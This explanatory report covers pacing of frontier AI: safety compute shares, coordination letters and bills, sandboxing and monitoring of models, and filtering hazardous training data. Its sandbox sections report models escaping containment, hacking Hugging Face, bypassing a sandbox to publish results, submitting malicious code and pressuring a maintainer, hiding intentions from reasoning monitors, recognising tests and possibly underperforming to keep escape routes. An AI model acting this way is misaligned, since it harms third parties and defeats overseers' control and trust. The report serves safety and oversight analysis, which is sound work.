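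Customers lose something whether safety compute comes from them or from capability research. If they give up chips directly, they get less service now, but new models arrive on time. If capability research gives up the chips, customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when the research ends. Gan limits the loss to 11.5% of the service customers would have received during the 18 months. At that limit, customers lose less by giving up chips directly if more than 63.5% of all compute can serve them once capability research has finished. Gan's main scenario assumes that 95% can.

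Within this limit, the company can take enough compute from customers to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8% throughout, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending more at the start works better, because early knowledge reduces all the later danger. The best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

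These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would lower that figure to 40%, which is also a judgement from that example. Because Gan assumed for the lower case that a pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion, both results are the same finding, that the plan cuts H by nearly half. Real safety research may not work that well, and Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured its productivity in these terms. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, that rivals don't react and that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips.

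The advice about where to take the compute from also changes if a company uses more than 64% of its compute for capability research, because each percentage point taken from that research then causes less delay. Gan cites an Anthropic filing which implies that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share may be below 64%. But Dean and Larsen's example company does use more than 64% for capability research, so the model supports their plan to take the compute from there.

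Gan also looked at a regulator who must choose fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. Not knowing this does little harm unless safety research also makes models more capable, in which case the probability of catastrophe can be 5.9 percentage points higher than with a better-informed choice. The difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research therefore affects risk as well as accounting.

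### Who slows down first

Few companies want to adopt any of these limits alone. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They want the option to buy time, but the letter doesn't call for a pause. Nolan (2026) reported on the letter the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison later put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being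 Able to Pace*.

The signatories describe something closer to Carlsmith's stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the others to, than to the prisoner's dilemma Axios calls it. If the signatories are right, reliable information about what competitors are doing could lead each side to hold back. However, investors may press companies to keep racing even when their researchers would rather stop, because about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

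One response to the problem is verified disclosure, with which a company could prove it had slowed down, or promise to slow down as long as its competitors did. Another is a law that binds all companies. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory federal safety rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Voters might support such a law, since 64% of American adults in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

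A national law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Lifland and colleagues reply that the law would slow them too, since they would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible for developers that follow the American frontier closely, but they could still catch up through their own research. The more they rely on that research, the less time an American slowdown would gain.

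Some critics don't think the companies should set the pace. In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may gain from rules that slow everyone equally. The rules could still be sound, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to write and enforce them.

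In November, Amodei went further and proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Parekh (2026) describes the proposal in *AI: Pacing 2.0* and reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. The 14 days appear to be a waiting period. If so, it is about a twentieth of the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind, and says its own training pause in September hurt its competitive position.

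OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards a limit by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist argued for this measure in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published the company's own scores, although they help competitors see where it stands. A commenter from the evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Efficiency gains are also a problem for the caps on research compute, since researchers could learn to get more from their 15%.

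But a limit on perplexity would also miss a lot of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Models built on base models with the same perplexity still improved by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3. Most of the progress at fixed perplexity probably came from post-training. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers could also make a capable model score badly on purpose, for instance by preventing it from ever producing the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite.

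Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since publishing the scores gives other companies something to compare with, but the proposal doesn't yet oblige anyone to slow down.

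A California bill, SB 27, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research and make them wait for a set period before using a new model to help with that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Both rules would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, the spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories with few sales. Lifland and colleagues favor the bill, but they advised one of its sponsors. The legislature had only just received the bill in December 2026, and much could change before it votes.

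## Sandboxing models during training, testing and use

Developers contain a model by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks, accounts and machines the model can reach. A cap on research compute can slow the arrival of a more capable model, but it does not contain a model already in training. In 2026, models under test got into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI twice paused some of its training while it strengthened its sandboxes.

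### What a sandbox restricts

A language model by itself only produces text, but it can affect other computers when developers connect it to software that runs parts of that text as commands. Developers call a model that works through a task this way an agent. A sandbox can limit which programs the agent may run, which files it may read or change, which computers it may contact, and which credentials (passwords and digital keys) it may use. It can also stop the agent after a set amount of computing time.

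Of the common kinds of sandbox, containers use the fewest computing resources. A container starts in about a second and needs little extra memory, so a company can run thousands at once. Programs in a container have their own view of the files and the network, but they share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a single flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine.

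A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own kernel. An agent that took over this kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor, the program that divides the real machine among the virtual ones. Hypervisors are usually much smaller than kernels, so they have fewer places for flaws. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory, which adds up when a training run needs a fresh environment for each of millions of attempts.

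The strongest option is separate hardware on a network with no physical connection to any other. No software flaw can link such a network to the internet, but people still have to carry data in and results out, and they can make mistakes. The company has to buy the machines, copy in every program and dataset the work requires, and send staff to the site when something breaks. For a frontier training run, it would have to isolate tens of thousands of chips.

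### A coding agent under three sets of permissions

Suppose an online shop charges some customers the wrong sales tax, and a programmer tells an agent to fix the bug. The worst the agent could do depends on its permissions, whether the cause is error, bad intent or an attacker's influence.

| Permissions | Worst outcome | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's own account, with internet access and the passwords to the live shop | The agent steals customers' data, deletes the orders, attacks other companies or puts harmful code into the live shop | Nothing |
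| A container with a copy of the code, no passwords, and a connection to one outside store of software packages | The agent leaks the code through that connection, takes over the host machine through a flaw in the kernel, or proposes a harmful fix | The agent can't examine the real orders that went wrong |
| A virtual machine with a copy of the code, no passwords, no network and a one-hour limit | The agent wastes an hour of computing or proposes a harmful fix | The agent also can't download missing software or look anything up |

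The last row applies only if the virtual machine contains the agent. Even then, the agent can propose a harmful fix. No sandbox can prevent this, because the programmer asked for a fix, so someone has to check it before it goes into the live shop.

The stricter permissions follow two old principles of computer security, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task requires. For example, an agent that fixes a tax calculation doesn't need permission to delete orders. Denial by default means forbidding everything not explicitly allowed, since a list of forbidden actions will leave out the ones its writer didn't think of.

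Engineers also try to use several independent layers of containment, so that an agent that gets through one still faces the next. If each of three layers stops 99% of attempts and they fail independently, one attempt in a million succeeds, but if the same flaw opens all three, one in a hundred does. Even a one-in-a-million chance may be too high for large groups of agents. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and if each agent in a group that size made 100 escape attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Agents can also learn from failed attempts, so their chances may improve.

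### From confinement to boxing

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before they had capable AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Even with the obvious routes blocked, the program could hide information in the bill it sends the customer, or vary the computer's speed in a pattern that the program's owner can observe. Lampson noted that total isolation would solve the problem but was impractical because useful programs need to call other programs.

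Bostrom's "boxing" applies the same idea to a machine that may be more intelligent than its guards. He added the danger that the machine might persuade a person to let it out, which Lampson didn't have to consider. James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy brought the two traditions together in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which is about machines at least as intelligent as humans. They expected careful developers to test such a machine before using it, but noted that the test itself might be dangerous because the machine could have reasons to tamper with it, copy itself onto the internet or manipulate the staff. A container therefore has to keep the machine in and let testers get results they can trust.

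The problem Lampson saw with total isolation remains, because a model that nobody can communicate with is safe but useless, and each connection that makes it more useful also gives it a way to do harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, responds by using different protections at different stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. From then on, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour, on classifiers that block dangerous actions, and on monitoring.

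### When isolation failed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack computer systems. It had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of work. The sandbox was supposed to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that they reached it anyway, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took solutions to the test from its production database. They also got into four accounts on four other services.

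Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests that they were only trying to solve the test. Hugging Face's security staff stopped the activity on their own systems, though refusals by commercial AI models had hampered them. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on 5 July, 日本時事新聞 reports, but didn't publicly say its models were responsible until 21 July. It has since shut down and encrypted the prototype.

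OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller incident involving a model built to work alone for very long periods. Employees told it to post its results only on an internal message board, but it spent an hour getting around its sandbox and then published them on a public website, as the general instructions for its task required. Previous models had given up when they met the same barrier. A sandbox may therefore have held for years partly because no model inside it kept trying to get out.

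Isolation failed again on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its rules. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but reached the real internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. This did far less damage than the July attack, but OpenAI had built the environment specifically to prevent such access.

### When nobody had closed the door

In two other incidents, which testers discovered in late July, the sandboxes were open to the internet from the start. On 25 July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute left internet access on so that the agents could fetch tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6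 Sol. That model used outside accounts and services without permission, but neither OpenAI nor the institute reported any resulting damage.

The other 17 events involved another company's models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the exercise began, and contained it within about an hour.

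The institute had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named some systems as off limits. It hadn't told them how they were allowed to use the open internet, and it lists this omission as a possible cause. Denying access by default would have addressed the omission, for example by letting the agents download from a few approved sites and contact nothing else.

The security company Irregular meant to isolate its tests and told the models they had no internet access, but it set up the environment incorrectly. A fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents in Irregular's tests.

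These incidents are poor evidence about how well sandboxes contain models, because the models didn't have to get through a barrier to reach the internet. A routine check of the connection before the test would have exposed Irregular's mistake. Better virtual machines would have made no difference at the institute, which had chosen to allow access. OpenAI has since said it will review how it and its outside testers agree on internet access, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test.

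The incidents are more informative about how models behave when the barrier is missing. The Irregular case could have been an honest mistake, since the model had reason to think that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. That explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5, because the rate of attacks did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person.

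### Two pauses at OpenAI

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. This was the first time the company had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

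OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had another reason to add them, because on 7 August an unreleased model called Astra had done so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems on its own. A sandbox is a well-protected software system, so such a model might be able to break out of it.

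Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), any job that runs model-written code needs a stronger sandbox, and a single breach must not be enough to give a model internet access. The strictest rules apply to Astra and all hacking-related work. OpenAI admits that the changes caused great cost and delay. It moved safety research to the new environments first, which reduces the conflict between containing models and studying them, but many other jobs stayed paused.

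Anthropic disagreed that a pause was necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued days earlier, citing a 186-page risk report, that it didn't need to slow down as long as its safeguards held. But a company can wrongly believe its safeguards hold, as OpenAI found a month later.

After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company would not resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. By the time training resumed, the company had added blocks in two independent layers.

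On 23 October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. Three barriers now surround a training job: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. These barriers are still weaker than physical separation because they depend on software and on people configuring it correctly.

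None of this is entirely new in principle. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) described least privilege, network access denied by default and extra isolation for containers. The later failures happened at a company that knew these principles, so adopting them on paper gives little reassurance.

### What monitoring costs

Because the barriers may fail, OpenAI also monitors its models. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The sequence matters because a long-running agent can take many steps that each look harmless but together lead to something its user would never have approved.

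The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff must pause the job unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. That is a smaller share of a whole training run. In the earlier example, a 70-billion-weight model uses 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Monitoring would add 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 5% of the 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP that the reinforcement learning takes in total. Its share of chip-hours would probably be higher, because chips usually work less efficiently when a model generates text than when it is being trained.

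Monitoring takes up chips that a competitor without it can use for research, and a company short of chips will notice the difference. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, but The Next Web notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the total cost.

Part of the system depends on reading a model's reasoning, which has known limits. OpenAI's own research found that this method doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. The classifiers and action records don't rely on the model's honesty in the same way, which is a good reason to use all three together.

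### Stopping a job

Detecting an escape helps only if someone can stop it. On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI has since built a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system breaks down. It works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop function. The delay occurs because the servers store a permission and recheck it only periodically. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

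If this system had been working and someone had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the model would have stopped within 19 minutes. Detection and human response account for almost all of that time, so cutting the remaining 35 seconds to zero would change little. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a person in the clearest cases. An undetected agent can still continue for as long as the job runs.

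### Evidence that the measures are enough

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make one as rigorous as theirs.

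The September run had something like a safety case. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded. Only the second assumption turned out to be true. Writing assumptions down gives testers specific claims to try to disprove.

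Drills would provide useful evidence. A company could stage violations at random times, without warning the staff on duty, and publish how many the monitors caught and how long each job took to stop. Such a drill might have revealed the broken shutdown before September.

A company can also instruct its own models to attack the sandbox. OpenAI does this continuously with teams of its strongest models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better to find these weaknesses in a supervised test than to have an unsupervised agent find them, but they show that the barriers still had serious flaws at the time of testing. Stronger evidence that the sandbox is secure would be a long series of well-funded attacks, some of them by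 outsiders, that found nothing new. Testers would have to repeat these attacks with each more capable model.

A clean record in ordinary use is only limited evidence that a sandbox is secure. If a company sees no escapes in 3,000 jobs, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At just under that rate, a million jobs would still produce nearly 1,000 escapes. The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed every escape and that future models will behave like past ones.

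OpenAI has tested its monitoring by replaying a small set of cases in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. The evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because OpenAI had used the same failures to design the safeguards and published no rates.

Tests of a model's behaviour can also mislead because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox in 3% of test scenarios, but identifies 90% of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those. All its attempts then come from the other 10%, where it tries to leave 30% of the time. In real use, where there are fewer signs of a test, it could try to leave ten times as often as the test result suggests.

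In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising a test, or both. Suspicion can also make a model more likely to attack, if it believes that nothing in the exercise is real.

If testers order a model to break out of its sandbox, the result measures what the model can do rather than what it would choose to do in real use, so it matters less whether the model knows it is being tested. The model could still fail on purpose to keep an escape route for later. Using several different models as attackers makes this less likely to go unnoticed, because all of them would have to hide the same flaw in the sandbox.

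## Withholding dangerous data from training

A sandbox restricts what a model can reach, but it doesn't change what the model has learned, and anyone who copies the weights can run them without the sandbox. Developers can also keep hazardous material out of the training data. If a model never learned how to make a virus spread more easily, users can't trick it into explaining how, and its weights are less dangerous if stolen.

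More often, developers train a model on nearly everything and then teach it to refuse harmful requests, which leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can consistently undo existing protections against tampering within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

### How a filter works

The developer first has to define which data is dangerous, which is difficult in a dual-use subject such as biology. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using WMDP-Bio, an existing set of test questions. The questions cover biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, so the researchers could publish their methods and most of their data.

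The next step is to screen every document with a keyword search, which takes little compute. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the hazardous subjects. This produced a list of about 6,000 terms, which a program then looked for in more than 400 million documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. About 92% of the documents used for pre-training passed immediately because they contained fewer than two of the terms.

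A word list can't distinguish a school textbook from a paper on making viruses more infectious, so the doubtful documents go to a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes at this scale. If 400,000 of the 400 million documents are hazardous, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will miss 20,000 hazardous documents and delete about four million harmless ones. A stricter threshold would miss fewer hazardous documents but delete more harmless ones.

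The developer can replace the deleted documents with harmless ones on similar subjects, so that the training data still includes plenty of science. After training, the developer compares the model with one trained on unfiltered data, testing both hazardous knowledge and general ability. The general tests are needed because a model ruined by the filter would also do badly on the hazardous knowledge tests, and the filter would seem to have worked.

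Some hazard test questions can also be answered without hazardous knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version of the test, their models had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

### What happened to the filtered models

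O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. By the 6ND formula, that is about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model, or less than a four-hundredth of the EU's threshold. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training, so compute is hardly an obstacle to filtering. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents.

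The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the hazard test. The researchers saw no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the hazardous text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections.

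One of those protections was circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without noticing.

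Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and, by the 6ND formula, used less than a thousandth of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run this attack could easily keep training. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This difficulty would probably stop most amateurs, but a government weapons programme already has the experts.

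A bigger limitation is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The researchers tested filtered models on 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the passage that contained its answer. An agent with web search could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help. Their reply is reasonable when one paper contains the whole answer, but less so when the model has to find and combine information from twenty papers that a novice wouldn't understand.

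Circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous passages supplied to them, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given such a passage. The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping to make it even harder to retrain. This gave no benefit beyond filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores on the hazard test, perhaps because it familiarised them with the subject.

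Anthropic's researchers got a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published the same month. They removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Its scores in general knowledge, science, prose and code didn't fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model scored so little above chance on the hazardous questions that the experiment is a poor guide to what filtering would do to a frontier model. The researchers also didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

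The researchers compared six kinds of classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was the most accurate on their labelled examples but was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used a small classifier to screen everything and, in one version, had Sonnet check what it flagged. Filtering with this combination slightly increased the trained model's score on hazardous questions, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone reduced it. The researchers suspect that their labelled examples, which a language model had written, didn't resemble real documents closely enough. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter's accuracy on such examples and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

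Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text, because a long review article may contain only a few dangerous paragraphs. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, explores filtering individual tokens instead.

It is hard to know how much dangerous data the leading developers withhold from training. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered its open-weight model's pre-training data, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about it.

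### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the ability to hack

Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily as the company did more post-training. Moonshot traced this to security-related material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

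The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

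Without the data removals, the new model would have scored 57 percentage points higher than K3. The removals reduced that gain by fewer than ten points, or about a sixth. The test may understate the effect because the unfiltered model was close to the maximum score. The same drop doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker who fails three times can usually try again, so the removals are probably a modest obstacle.

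Moonshot's modest goal was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The removals mattered to that goal because without them K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's model, which people could already download, instead of below it. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A company that follows this rule can still publish a very dangerous model if someone else has already released a more dangerous one.

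### Facts are easier to withhold than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. If a laboratory discovers by experiment which mutations help a virus infect a new host, a model can't easily work out the result from unrelated documents. Filtering out the few papers that report it therefore removes most of the model's chances to learn it.

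Hacking depends on some facts of this kind, such as the details of a known flaw. But much of it consists of reading code carefully and working out what the program will do with an input its author didn't expect. Programmers need the same skill to fix bugs, so a model can acquire it from ordinary programming data. Reinforcement learning strengthens the skill, because the model can discover useful methods by trial and error even if no document describes them. Moonshot could have weakened the skill more by removing general programming tasks, but then few people would have wanted the model.

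Kimi is an imperfect test of this explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning. Some of the difference between the results may therefore come from when the developers started filtering, although K3's low score suggests that most of the new model's hacking ability came later.

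General tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, may be even harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. One proposed explanation is that a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

The distinction between facts and skills also changes as models improve. A sufficiently capable model might infer a biological fact that today's models have to read in a paper, in which case removing the paper would achieve much less.

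### Controlling the datasets

*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the developers of the biology model Evo 2 trained it on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life, but deliberately left out viruses that can infect human cells. As a result, the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. However, filtering by one developer doesn't stop another from using the excluded data.

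However, Evo 2's weights and the genomes of many viruses are public. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses. Excluding such data from training had weakened the model, but fine-tuning made it better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity.

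Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most dangerous data before any AI developer gets it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter access at each level:

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed, with activity logs and limits on downloads |
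| BDL-2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which hosts they can infect | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approved uses, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading the data. Staff check the results before releasing them, and researchers can't export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. British health researchers already study patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, but nobody has shown that the method works for large AI training runs.

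The rules would cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public, so they wouldn't stop anyone from fine-tuning Evo 2 on known viruses. They would mainly affect functional data, which record what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies the shortage of such data as a current barrier to more capable models. The proposal is therefore more promising than it first appears, although automated laboratories could soon produce functional data much faster.

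The levels assume that biology is too complex for a model to predict how a virus behaves from its genome alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be true but also question it, and some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If that approach keeps improving, restricting functional data will matter less, and the levels will need revision.

### Defenders need the same data

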